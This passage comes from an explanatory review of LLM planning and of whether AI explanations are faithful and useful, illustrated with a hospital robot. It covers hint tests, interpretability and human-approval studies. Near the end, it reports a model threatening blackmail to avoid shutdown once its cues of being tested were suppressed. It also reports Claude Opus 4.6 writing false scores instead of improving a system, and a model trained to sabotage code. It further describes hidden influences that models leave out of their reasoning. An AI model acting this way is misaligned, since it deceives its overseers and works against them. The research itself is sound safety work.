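Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than the best conventional planner, Scorpion Maidu, although each planner had only 30 minutes and one processor core per problem. The results differed widely between domains. In a domain about tightening nuts with spanners, Gemini solved all 45 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 30. In a domain about planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

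Some of Gemini's success with random names may come from memory, since its written reasoning shows that it recognised four of the domains from their structure. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only one to four fewer problems than with normal names.

Names still matter for other models and under other conditions. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed the facts in blocks-world problems without otherwise changing the problems, and the share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. The model never refused to answer, but more of its actions were malformed or impossible. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini's performance fell far less, but it reasoned at much greater length about problems with random names, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens (word fragments). A model that plans well with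 words like "lift" and "ward" may therefore do worse, or need more computing power, with the codes in a hospital's database.

In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, any valid plan counted, not just the shortest. The tasks also had no durations or deadlines, so the results don't show how well a model would plan the hospital robot's trip. The models need far more computing power than a conventional planner, which often finishes in seconds.

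### Explaining a plan the model has made

A language model's plan that passes a validator, the kind of program that checked the plans in these tests, is as safe to use as any other valid plan. But the validator doesn't check the model's explanation. For example, a model could produce a valid plan that sends the robot up the ramp but falsely explain that the lift is closed until minute 20.

One remedy is to build the explanation from the planning model instead of using the language model's own. Mahesar and Parsons's dialogue could justify each step of a language model's plan this way, but, as with any other planner, it would not show how the model found the plan. According to its written reasoning, Gemini often solves blocks-world problems by putting every block on the table and building the goal from there, even if some blocks are already in the right place. If a person asks why Gemini took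 apart a finished stack, the dialogue can show that the move was possible, but not that it was unnecessary and came from a general strategy. The written reasoning might show this, if it accurately records how the model works.

Answering questions about rejected alternatives still requires a conventional planner or another exhaustive method. If the nurse asks why the robot didn't take the lift, the answer may be that no plan using the lift meets the deadline. A validator can't confirm this, because it only checks whether a given plan works. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models aren't guaranteed to find a plan when one exists, so a model's failure to find a route by the lift is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

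## Checking whether an explanation reports the real reasoning

A validator can confirm that the ramp plan works, and the closure notice can confirm that the lift was closed, but neither shows that the system chose the ramp because of the closure. Whether this needs checking depends on what the explanation claims, which depends on how the system produced the explanation.

### Where the explanation comes from

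| Design | What the explanation claims | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| An argument graph selects the plan | These arguments decided the plan | Built in, if the graph alone makes the choice |
| A program builds arguments after planning | The plan is valid, or better than an alternative | Irrelevant to the claim |
| A language model describes its own decision | This is why the model chose the plan | A matter for testing |

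In Eberding and colleagues' design, the agent commits to a plan because it has arguments that counter every attack it can find, and it gives those same arguments as its explanation. The explanation is sure to match the agent's real reasoning only if nothing else influences the choice. Their program, AERA, already favors some actions over others based on its confidence in its knowledge. If two plans were both fully defended and AERA picked the one with the higher confidence, the argument graph would omit the reason for that choice. An engineer can look for such gaps by reading the program.

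Mahesar and Parsons use arguments only to show that a finished plan is valid, which works whether or not the planner used those arguments. Explanations can easily overstate this. "The ramp meets the deadline and the lift doesn't" only compares the routes, but "The robot took the ramp because the lift was closed" gives the robot's reason for its choice, which arguments built afterwards can't establish.

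Nothing in a language model's design ensures that its explanation of a decision matches the process that produced the decision. If the model writes a chain of thought before it answers, that text becomes part of its input and can affect the answer. But the answer may also depend on something in the prompt that the chain of thought never mentions. An explanation written after the decision can't have influenced it.

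### Changing the facts

Suppose the hospital lets a language model choose the robot's route. The model receives the travel times, the deadline and the closure notice, and answers, "Ramp, because the lift is closed until minute 15." A tester can check the stated reason in four steps:

1. Record the route and the reason.
2. Change the fact that the reason names and leave everything else alone. Here, the new notice states that the lift runs all day.
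3. Ask again, several times, because a language model can answer the same question differently.
4. See whether the route and the reason change together.

If the closure was the real reason, the model should now choose the lift, which arrives at minute 8. If it still chooses the ramp and explains that ramps are more reliable, the closure probably didn't determine its first choice. But the closure might have been one of two sufficient reasons. If the hospital also banned robots from the lift, the ban would still rule out the lift after the closure was removed, so the tester should also try removing both.

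The tester can also change something that the explanation doesn't mention, such as the order in which the prompt lists the routes. If the decision changes but the explanation cites travel times in both runs, the explanation is at best incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, mention earlier tests of this type, which insert words that change a model's answer and check whether its explanation reflects them.

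### Planting a hint

In a hint test, the tester adds a clue that points to a particular answer and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the clue. Turpin and colleagues used this method in 2023 and found that a suggested answer, such as one attributed to an expert, could sway models even when their written reasoning didn't mention the suggestion. Those models are now several generations old, and developers have since trained models specifically to reason at length before answering.

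Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested two such reasoning models in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Anthropic also found that when training led a model to exploit hints more, its reasoning mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose developers have published the weights, the numbers that define a trained model. The steps, with the numbers for each, were as follows:

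1. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, giving 5,976 answers.
2. Each model answered the same questions again under six types of hint, giving 35,856 answers. Every hint pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. Young kept the cases in which the answer had changed to the hinted option. One type of hint only reordered the options and gave the models no text to mention. The other five produced 10,276 changed answers in 29,880 attempts, or about 34%.
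4. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning in each of these cases relied on the hint openly. It did in 7,161 cases, or 69.7%.

In the remaining 3,115 cases, the hint seems to have changed the answer without any such acknowledgement. Young also used a second method, which first searched the reasoning for phrases such as "the professor said" and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. By this method, 82.6% of the hints were acknowledged, and the number of unacknowledged cases fell to 1,791.

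| Hint | Changed answers | Acknowledged, by the single judge | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this is the answer" | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The automated grader expects this answer" | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
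| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

How often the professor hint swayed the models without being acknowledged depends heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. A model may mention the professor's opinion and then present its answer as the result of independent reasoning. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a judge looking for reliance on the hint may not. The number of unacknowledged cases is therefore about 55 with the phrase search and about 940 with the judge.

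The rates also varied widely between models, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, according to the single judge. Model size explained little of the variation, since two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's test and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge had a looser standard for what counted as an acknowledgement, and that the provider may have updated the model between the two tests. His higher figures are therefore not good evidence of progress since 2025.

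All of Young's hints were also wrong, whereas the clues in a hospital's prompt would usually be right. In a study Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this holds more generally, models are least likely to mention an influence when it leads to a good decision.

The final answer can also leave out a hint that the chain of thought acknowledges. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suspects that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, so they had little reason to discuss anything else. Whichever explanation is right, a faithful chain of thought can't help the nurse if the robot's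 screen shows only the final answer.

### Altering the written reasoning

Another approach is to change the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes too. Suppose a model writes that the lift is closed, then chooses the ramp. If it still chooses the ramp after a tester deletes that sentence, the sentence was probably not needed. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them and inserted mistakes into them. They found that how much the answers depended on the text varied from task to task.

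Zaman and Srivastava use later versions of these tests to dispute what hint tests show. They argue that a model's computation is spread over many parts working at once, so any account of it in sentences must leave something out. An explanation that omits a hint may therefore be incomplete without being unfaithful.

They first ran a hint test on three small models, and it labelled at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful in every setting. They then applied two other tests to the chains that had failed:

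- *Filler tokens.* Replace the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the text was contributing to it. More than 20% of the failed chains passed this test in many settings, and up to 60% in one.
- *Unlearning.* Train the model to forget one reasoning step, then ask the question again without a chain of thought. If the answer changes, the step reflected something that the model uses. For the smallest Llama model tested, at least half of the failed chains that the method could assess passed.

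The researchers also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the written reasoning. Let *x* be the question without the hint and *x*ₕ the question with it, and let *c* and *c*ₕ be the chains of thought that the model writes for each. If *p*(*x*, *c*) is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over many questions,

direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)
indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

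For example, suppose the hint is a note that the ward manager prefers the ramp, and that without the note the model gives the ramp a probability of 0.10. Adding the note but keeping the old reasoning raises the probability to 0.30, so the direct effect is 0.20. Removing the note but keeping the reasoning the model wrote with the note present raises it from 0.10 to 0.45, so the indirect effect is 0.35. The reasoning therefore carries some of the note's influence, even if it never mentions the manager.

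For the professor hint, the indirect effect differed significantly from zero in all three small models on every set of questions, so the chains of thought influenced the answers and were not just rationalisations of answers already fixed. When the metadata contained an answer key, the direct effect was generally larger, which suggests that the models mostly took the answer from the key and justified it afterwards.

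However, a written reason can help cause a decision and still mislead its reader. After seeing the manager's note, the model might write that the lift is often slow and then choose the ramp because of that sentence. But it would not have written the sentence without the note, which the explanation leaves out. Even if we call this omission "incompleteness", a nurse who reads the explanation will expect the ramp again tomorrow, when there may be no note.

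Zaman and Srivastava also let the models try repeatedly. They reason that if a model omits a hint only because its account is compressed, it should mention the hint in some attempts. With 16 attempts, the probability that at least one mentioned the professor was close to 0.9 for one model but below 0.5 for the other two. For the other two types of hint, extra attempts hardly raised the probability of a mention.

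Even the high figure is compatible with rare disclosure. If a model mentions the hint in 10 out of 100 attempts, a random selection of 16 contains at least one mention with a probability of

1 − C(90, 16) / C(100, 16) ≈ 0.84

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. A nurse who reads one explanation would have only a 10% chance of seeing the hint.

The researchers report that when their judging model marked a chain of thought as mentioning the hint, it was right only 36% of the time, and that it found only 31% of the real mentions. They repeated the filler and unlearning tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words, and the conclusions did not change.

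### Predicting new cases

Testers can also check whether an explanation helps people predict what the system will do, a property called *simulatability*. They show readers an explanation, describe some new situations, and ask what the system will do in each. They then compare the readers' predictions with the system's actual decisions. A second group makes predictions without the explanation, because people can sometimes guess well without one.

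Suppose the robot explains, "I'm taking the ramp because the lift is closed", and the lift is closed on 4 of the next 20 mornings. Readers who see the explanation predict the ramp on those 4 mornings and the lift on the other 16, while readers who don't see it expect the robot to take the ramp again on all 20.

| Planner | Correct with the explanation | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Compares both routes | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
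| Always tries the ramp first | 4 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The explanation is sound in both rows, since the lift was closed on the first morning, but it makes predictions much worse for the planner with the fixed order.

The result depends on which new cases the tester chooses. If the prompt contains the manager's note in every case, a reader can still predict every answer correctly from an explanation that leaves the note out. Zaman and Srivastava likewise point out that an explanation can omit a hint that influenced a model's answer and still be detailed enough for a reader to reproduce that answer.

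### Looking inside the model

Hint tests can only detect influences that the tester thought to plant. Monitoring a model's chain of thought can reveal others, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this is harder with GPT-6 Astra than with its predecessor. It also reports that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. One alternative is to examine the model's internal activity.

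Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of this activity that a model can put into words. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, or vector, for every word fragment. The researchers measured how a small change in the vector at layer ℓ affects the final layer, both at the same position in the text and at later ones. They averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

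*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*), for all *t*′ ≥ *t*

where *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the vector at layer ℓ and position *t*. Multiplying a vector by *J*ℓ and applying the model's usual last step gives every word in its vocabulary a score. The top words are the ones that the vector generally disposes the model to write, now or later. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, and they call the patterns that it finds, in small combinations, the J-space. At any moment, these patterns account for no more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

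Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the researchers told the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby", so its answer depended on the pattern.

They then split the model's representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it, and swapped each part separately at equal strength. The inside part made up only 6–7% of the representation's variation. Swapping it moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part. When they also stopped the outside part from re-entering the J-space in later layers, its effect fell to zero.

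So a model's report can be accurate about a small part of its activity, but the rest also shapes what the model does. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the same research, gives an example in which the two differ. The researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" pattern with "French". The model then said the language was French when asked to name it, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

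These experiments test whether a model can report what is currently active. Explaining a decision is harder, because the model has to identify what caused it. A model might correctly report that "ramp" is active without reliably explaining why.

The lens can nevertheless reveal possible reasons that the output leaves out. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never did so, but the lens showed that words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active before it wrote anything. When the researchers switched off the patterns related to being tested, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on signs that the situation was staged.

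In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead. While it wrote the false scores, "manipulation" was active. That word could reflect either a plan to deceive or a recognition that the edit would count as deception. The evidence is firmer when researchers already know the answer. In a model they had deliberately trained to sabotage code, "secretly" and "fraud" were active on ordinary coding requests, while an unmodified model showed nothing similar.

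Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. Its basic form can find only concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment, so it might show "closed" or "lift" but not "the lift is closed until minute 15". It can suggest which concepts the reasoning involved, but a tester still has to work out how they led to a plan.

### Is a checkable argument enough?

Cakar and Kristensson think that searching for a machine's inner reasoning is the wrong goal. They would judge machines as people judge one another, by arguments that can be checked, and they want a verification method that treats human and machine text the same. They add that common techniques for explaining a model's output afterwards don't show that the output is correct, and that models' internals keep getting harder to understand as the models grow more complex.

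Checking an argument can give people good grounds for accepting a plan, however the model found it. For example, a nurse can verify that the lift is closed and that the ramp meets the deadline. But the argument graph comes from finished text, so it can be faithful only to that text, which may not report the model's real reasoning.

Vasileiou and colleagues want people to be able to change the reasoning that produces a decision. They think most explanation tools, even those that answer "what if" questions, treat that reasoning as fixed. They propose an editable argument graph instead, in which a physician's objection to a drug can change the recommendation.

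An edit that changes the recommendation also shows that the graph determines it. The proposal is therefore closer to Eberding and colleagues' design than to an explanation added afterwards. But if a language model writes the arguments, the graph doesn't show why the model chose those arguments. A model that favoured one drug for some other reason could supply three good arguments for it and one weak argument against it. The solver would evaluate them correctly, and the physician could correct the result only if she knew which arguments were missing.

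For this reason, a third group of researchers looks for evidence inside the model. A sound argument can accompany a decision made for a different reason. For example, a government might cite road safety when it wants the income from speeding fines. Even if every premise checks out, the people affected may still object to the motive. This matters for software because, as the sabotage experiment shows, the model's code could look unremarkable while the model pursued a harmful goal.

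Research on people supports part of Cakar and Kristensson's comparison. In an experiment described by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977, shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right much more often than the one on the far left, but none gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. This resembles a hint test in which the order of the options sways an AI system's answer but its explanation cites something else. If people can be sincerely wrong about their own reasons, it is sensible to judge a proposal by its evidence rather than by its author's account of how they reached it.

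But the same research undermines the idea that we can tell from a good argument how somebody reasoned. And people don't always accept a good argument as enough. We expect a judge with a financial interest in a case to step aside, however well reasoned the ruling would be, because outsiders can't tell whether the interest influenced it.

Machines are also easier to test than people. Researchers can give a language model the same choice a thousand times with no memory of its earlier answers, or replace one concept in its internal representation and see what it chooses. They can't do either with a shopper choosing stockings. This evidence is worth using where it is available, even though people manage without it.

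### When soundness is enough

| Purpose | What the explanation needs |
|---|---|
| Decide whether to accept today's plan | Soundness |
| Show that the plan obeys a rule | Soundness |
| Predict what the system will do tomorrow | Faithfulness |
| Find and repair a fault | Faithfulness |
| Look for bias or a hidden goal | Faithfulness |
| Decide whether the system may act without review | Both |

A nurse who only wants her medicine on time can use a sound explanation of the ramp plan even if the planner never considered the lift. A technician whose robot is following last week's closure notice needs to know the false premise the planner used, which a sound explanation would leave out. The hospital's managers need more than the nurse or the technician does before they let the robot travel unsupervised, because they are approving future decisions that nobody will check individually.

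A sound argument protects the nurse only on the points it covers. Suppose ten routes meet the deadline and the system has an undisclosed preference for the one that passes its supplier's vending machines. "This route arrives by minute 16" would be a sound argument for any of the ten, so the system could still choose based on that preference. "No route arrives earlier" would rule out most of them, and the nurse could check it without knowing the system's motives. She still wouldn't know whether the chosen route costs more or disturbs more patients than another, unless somebody had included those factors in the comparison.

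## Testing whether explanations help people

An explanation can be sound and faithful without helping a nurse judge whether to accept the robot's plan. Testing whether it helps requires an experiment with people, and the result depends heavily on what the researchers measure.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to test it on the ward | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Ask which route the robot will take if the lift reopens at minute 10 | People who say they understand may predict wrongly |
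| Quality of the final decision | Compare the plan she settles on with the best one available | If the planner is good, approving everything scores well |
| Detection of bad plans | Show her plans with known faults and count how many she rejects | Rejecting everything also catches every fault |
| Trust | Ask her to rate it | The system may not deserve it |
| Time | Time her decision and log what she checks | A fast decision may be an unchecked one |

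A rise in trust is an improvement only if people trusted the system too little before. If the planner is working from last week's closure notice, a useful explanation should make the nurse trust the planner less. Researchers call trust *calibrated* if it is high when the system is right and low when it is wrong. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) also distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do with the advice. For example, a nurse may rate the robot as highly trustworthy and still phone the ward to check.

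Many studies of planning tools measure people's attitudes. For example, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *U-Define*, let people mark each of their requirements for a plan as a strict rule or a flexible preference, and found that this improved perceived usefulness, perceived performance and satisfaction. Such ratings help to predict whether people will keep using a tool, but they reveal little about whether anyone will notice a bad plan. Testing the accuracy of the tool's answers doesn't show this either. The scores in the lunar rover study of Ho and colleagues measure the assistant's answers, and a scientist could still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

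### When people accept more of everything

Suppose a hospital shows ward managers 100 good plans and 100 bad ones, with and without an explanation.

| Plans | Accepted without explanation | Accepted with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 good plans | 70 | 90 |
| 100 bad plans | 30 | 60 |

Across good and bad plans, the explanation lowers the share of correct decisions from 70% to 65%, because the managers accept 20 more good plans but also 30 more bad ones. If the hospital had tested only good plans, it would have seen only the improvement.

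Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell two things apart, gives a way to see what has changed. It measures the ability to discriminate as

*d*′ = *z*(share of good plans accepted) − *z*(share of bad plans accepted)

where *z* converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Without the explanation, *d*′ is 0.52 + 0.52, or about 1.05. With it, *d*′ is 1.28 − 0.25, or 1.03. The managers are about as good at telling the plans apart as they were before, and have simply become readier to say yes. The hospital could have had much the same effect by telling them to be less strict.

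Being less strict may still be worthwhile. Let accepting a good plan be worth 1 unit more than rejecting it, and let accepting a bad plan cost *k* units more than rejecting it. If *b* of every 100 plans are bad, the explanation changes the total value by

0.20 × (100 − *b*) − 0.30 × *b* × *k*

| Bad plans per 100 | Extra good plans accepted | Extra bad plans accepted | Net value if *k* = 1 | Net value if *k* = 10 |
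|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.6 | 0.6 | +19.0 | +13.6 |
| 10 | 18 | 3 | +15 | −12 |
| 25 | 15 | 7.5 | +7.5 | −60 |
| 50 | 10 | 15 | −5 | −140 |

The explanation's benefit and harm are equal when *b* = 200 / (2 + 3*k*), where *b* is the number of bad plans per 100 and *k* is the harm from a bad plan divided by the gain from a good one. That is 40 bad plans per 100 when *k* = 1, but only about 6 when *k* = 10.

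The share of bad plans depends on the planner. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three language models write plans for the same 200 questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the program couldn't read, GPT-4o-mini produced 28 faulty plans, and GPT-5-mini produced 5, or 2.5%. If the harm from a bad plan were ten times the benefit from a good one, the invented explanation would be harmful overall with GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o-mini and helpful with GPT-5-mini. If the harm were 30 times the benefit, even 2.5% would be slightly too many.

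### Designing the test

A sound test therefore needs to include plans with known faults, and to report separately how often people accept good plans and how often they accept faulty ones. For the hospital robot, some plans might send it to a closed lift or up a blocked ramp. Others should have faults that the explanation is unlikely to reveal, such as an outdated closure notice that causes the same error in both the plan and its explanation. The system should explain the faulty plans exactly as it would in normal use. If the researchers write deliberately weak explanations for them, people will seem better at spotting faults than they are.

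A test needs at least three groups, with people assigned at random. The first group sees only the plan, the second also gets a simple explanation, such as "Arrives at minute 14, deadline minute 16", and the third gets the full arguments. Without the second group, researchers can't tell whether the arguments helped or whether any relevant sentence would have helped as much. All three groups should be able to look up the same facts, including the closure notice. The home-robot experiment of Vasileiou and colleagues did not meet this requirement.

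The test also has to be large enough to detect harm. If each person judges one bad plan, about 40 people per group give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 30% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% takes nearly 1,400 per group. If a small study finds no significant increase in the acceptance of bad plans, that is therefore only weak evidence that explanations do no harm.

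If only one plan in 40 is bad, as with GPT-5-mini, a test at that rate would need a very large number of decisions. Researchers can instead include more faulty plans than people would normally see, then use the formula above to work out the value at the real rate. But someone who finds a fault in every second plan will probably stay suspicious, while a nurse who has approved 39 good plans in a row may not read the fortieth. The share of bad plans accepted in the laboratory may therefore be lower than the share accepted on the ward.

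### Does it help to know which goals conflict?

Fouilhé and colleagues measured the quality of people's decisions directly. Participants had 15 minutes to choose activities for the family's day, and earned a bonus of up to £5 depending on the total value of their best workable selection. They knew the highest possible value was 27. They asked about conflicts either through the language model or by choosing from the menu of fixed questions.

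| | Language model (66 people) | Templates (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value of best selection | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| People who reached 27 | 10 | 9 |
| Mean time in minutes | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| Mean number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |
| Correlation between questions asked and value reached | 0.33 | −0.16 |

The difference of 0.3 points in value was not significant. The scores varied so widely that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 points in favour of the templates to 1.8 in favour of the language model. But people who used the language model gave higher ratings, and the difference was significant on the two questions about whether the explanations had helped them improve their plans and had made the task less difficult. They felt more helped without doing measurably better, so it is useful to collect both scores and ratings.

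They also asked half as many questions as the template group, but didn't necessarily receive less information, because one question can require many lookups. For example, "Can I add any other goals while keeping these?" makes the system look up every remaining activity. Their 11.4 questions came to 41.7 lookups, compared with 22.8 for the template group. The convenience of asking once may explain some of the higher ratings.

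In the language-model group only, people who asked more questions tended to reach a higher value. Fouilhé and colleagues see this as a sign that people benefit from engaging with the interface. But it's a correlation, and a fairly modest one, accounting for about 11% of the variation in scores. Keener participants may have both asked more questions and worked harder at the puzzle. That would presumably produce a correlation in the template group too, though the number of clicks may be a poorer measure of keenness there. To find out whether asking helps, the researchers would have to vary the number of questions themselves, for instance by limiting some people to five.

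Fouilhé and colleagues also kept only participants who had used the explanations at least once, so the results don't show how the interface works for someone who ignores the explanations. Participants saw which activities each plan achieved but not the plan itself, so they could not have caught a faulty one.

Fouilhé and colleagues also had no group without explanations, because an earlier study had already made that comparison. *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations of conflicting goals on 100 people in each of three planning domains. People with access to the explanations found better trade-offs than those without. A small preliminary study in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* had suggested the same. The 2022 study is the best evidence here that an explanation can improve people's decisions, and it comes from a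 task where people have to search among many combinations and the explanation shows which ones can't work.

Eifler and colleagues take the better trade-offs as a sign that people understood the planning task better. That may be right, but people could also do well by dropping goals that the explanation lists as conflicting, without learning why they conflict. Giving them a similar problem afterwards without explanations would show whether they had learned this.

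### Approving a plan before an agent carries it out

He, Demartini and Gadiraju studied what people do when a plan may be wrong. Their 248 participants worked with an agent built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then an old language model. The agent wrote a numbered plan for each of six everyday tasks, then carried it out in a simulation, turning each main step into one action. Three of the six plans were flawed.

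The researchers divided people into four groups of 60 to 64. Two groups could edit the plan before the agent started and two could not. Within each pair, one group let the agent run by itself, while the other approved or corrected every action. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The table shows the answers of the 127 people who could not edit the plan, next to how often the agent succeeded when it ran by itself. The answers are calculated from the published group figures.

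| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Agent succeeded alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 84% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 84% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% |
| Set an alarm | Correct | 95% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 86% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, people trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the correct ones, so judging by this question, they could not tell the two apart.

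The experiment can't separate the effects of plan quality and risk, because all the flawed plans were for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, such as payments. The scoring is also debatable. Participants who trusted the credit card plan were marked as mistaken, even though the agent usually paid the bill correctly. Trusting the plan for Japan counted as good judgement, but the agent then nearly always picked an itinerary that didn't match the request.

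In the clearest case, the currency plan, the customer wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars, and the plan put both transactions into one step. The agent performs only one action per step, so it always missed one of them. A tutorial had told the participants about this rule, but 84% still trusted the plan.

Letting people edit the plans raised the success rate for the currency task only from zero to between 10% and 13%, and people also edited plans that had nothing wrong with them. When the agent ran by itself, success in setting the alarm fell from 95% with the original plan to 75% with edited ones. Having people approve each action helped more with the trip to Japan, raising the success rate from 6% to 23%, but most people still approved the wrong itinerary. Both forms of control made the work more demanding and left people less confident, and neither significantly changed how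 much people said they trusted the agent.

One participant admitted to mostly leaving the plans alone because "they looked fine". He, Demartini and Gadiraju suspect this problem was general, because every plan was tidy, logically arranged and covered most of what the task required. If a hospital asks a nurse to press "approve" before the robot sets off, the nurse may approve nearly every plan, including the bad ones.

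### Rising trust and falling effort

Trust and checking can also move in opposite directions during a single session. He, Kim and colleagues watched 13 people from an industry research lab repair plans, drawn as diagrams of steps for several AI agents, that could contain errors. Each person repaired four plans with a basic editor and four with an advanced one, which could use a language model to merge several steps into one or split a step up.

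Before the session, participants rated their trust in information from language models at an average of 3.62 on a 7-point scale. Afterwards, they rated their trust in the merge and split functions at 5.54. The two questions are about different things, so the higher rating may not be the rise in trust that the researchers describe. A person may doubt what a chatbot says about history and still trust it to split a step in two. The study also had only 13 participants and no comparison group, so the size of the change means little.

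The participants' behavior is more informative. Early on, they recalculated numbers and inspected intermediate results, but later they often accepted answers that merely looked plausible. He, Kim and colleagues attribute this to fatigue, which is believable in sessions that lasted from 70 minutes to nearly three hours. Participants may also have learned which results were reliable and sensibly stopped checking them. The researchers don't report how many checks people made, so it's hard to say how steeply checking declined. Planting the same kind of error early for some people and late for others would show whether the decline led people to miss more errors.

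The advanced editor took less mental effort, with an average rating of 3.9 compared with 4.4 for direct editing in the basic version. People reached the correct final answer in 33 of 52 tasks with it and in 37 of 52 without it. This difference is too small to show that the advanced editor reduced accuracy, but there is no sign of the improvement the researchers expected.

Separate tests of the merge function show why it would be a mistake to trust it for every kind of merge. On maths problems, plans gave the right answer 86% of the time when the function had merged consecutive steps, but never when it had merged parallel steps. A user who has seen ten good merges of consecutive steps would have good reason to trust the function, and no warning that it fails on parallel ones.

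### Accepting wrong advice, and what might reduce it

*Over-reliance* means following advice that is wrong or worse than one's own judgement. Neither experiment with faulty plans showed people the same faulty plan with and without reasons, so neither tested whether explanations increase over-reliance. Evidence from other tasks suggests they can. He, Demartini and Gadiraju cite a fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues in which convincing explanations from a language model led people to over-rely on it when it was wrong. They also cite work on the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which an explanation leaves people thinking they understand a system better than they do.

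Explanations don't always have this effect. According to the same review of earlier work, they have reduced over-reliance in some settings and made people less likely to ignore good advice in others, but the results have not been very consistent. It probably matters whether the explanation makes the error easier to see. The nurse has nothing to check if the explanation is "The robot will use the lift, which is the fastest route", but if it is "The robot will use the lift, which the notice of 3 May lists as open", she can see at once that the notice is a week old.

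He, Demartini and Gadiraju suggest two ideas that they did not test. The first is to show the agent's predicted action next to each step of a plan. This would have suited the currency task, where the user would have seen two transactions in the step but only one in the action beside it. The second is to have the agent run the whole plan in a simulation first, so that people can judge the result as well as the text. That might have exposed the wrong itinerary for Japan before anyone paid for it.

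Software can catch some faults without relying on a person's attention. In Lee and colleagues' system, a program called a model checker reports which strict rules a plan breaks, while a language model judges the flexible preferences. A hospital could check the deadline and the quiet zone this way and leave the nurse to consider what the rules don't cover. People might then take "all rules satisfied" to mean that the plan is good, so this message needs testing with faulty plans too.

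Other remedies focus on the reader. Training and feedback on past mistakes have helped in some experiments. Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that "cognitive forcing", which makes people think about a decision before they can take the advice, can reduce over-reliance. For example, the nurse might have to choose a route before seeing the robot's choice. This takes time, and she may reject some good plans she would otherwise have accepted.

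In the invented example, whether it is worth having the managers choose a route first depends on how many plans are bad. Suppose a good plan gains one unit, a bad plan loses ten, and 10 of every 100 plans are bad. The explanation alone then loses 12 units per 100 plans compared with no explanation. Now suppose that choosing a route first lowers the acceptance of good plans from 90% to 85% and of bad plans from 60% to 40%. The managers then accept 13.5 more good plans and one more bad plan per 100 than they would with no explanation, for a net gain of 3.5 units. If only 2 plans in 100 were bad, the gain over no explanation would be 12.7 units with the extra step and 13.6 without it, so the hospital could leave the step out.
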